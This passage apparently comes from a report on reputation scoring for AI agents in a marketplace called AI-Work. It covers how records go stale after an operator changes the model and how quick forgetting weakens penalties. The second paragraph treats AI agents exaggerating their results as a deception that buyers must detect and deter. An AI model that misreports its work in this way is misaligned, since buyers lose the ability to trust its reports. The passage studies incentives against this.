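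Records also go out of date when an operator changes the underlying model. AI-Work doesn't cover this, because its agents' skills can rise but never fall. Suppose an agent has completed 90% of 50 jobs and its new version completes only 60%. If the buyer gives the old results full weight, its estimate takes about 50 more jobs to fall to 75%. If the buyer counts them as only ten results, this takes about ten jobs. Discarding them would make the agent a newcomer again, even if the update had improved it.

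Faster forgetting also weakens deterrence, because a detected exaggeration soon stops mattering. Under the standard settings in AI-Work, a result loses half its influence with each new job. If a caught agent lost 0.05 on its next job, half that on the one after, and so on, the total loss would be 0.10, less than a third of the loss needed to keep an agent honest in the example above.
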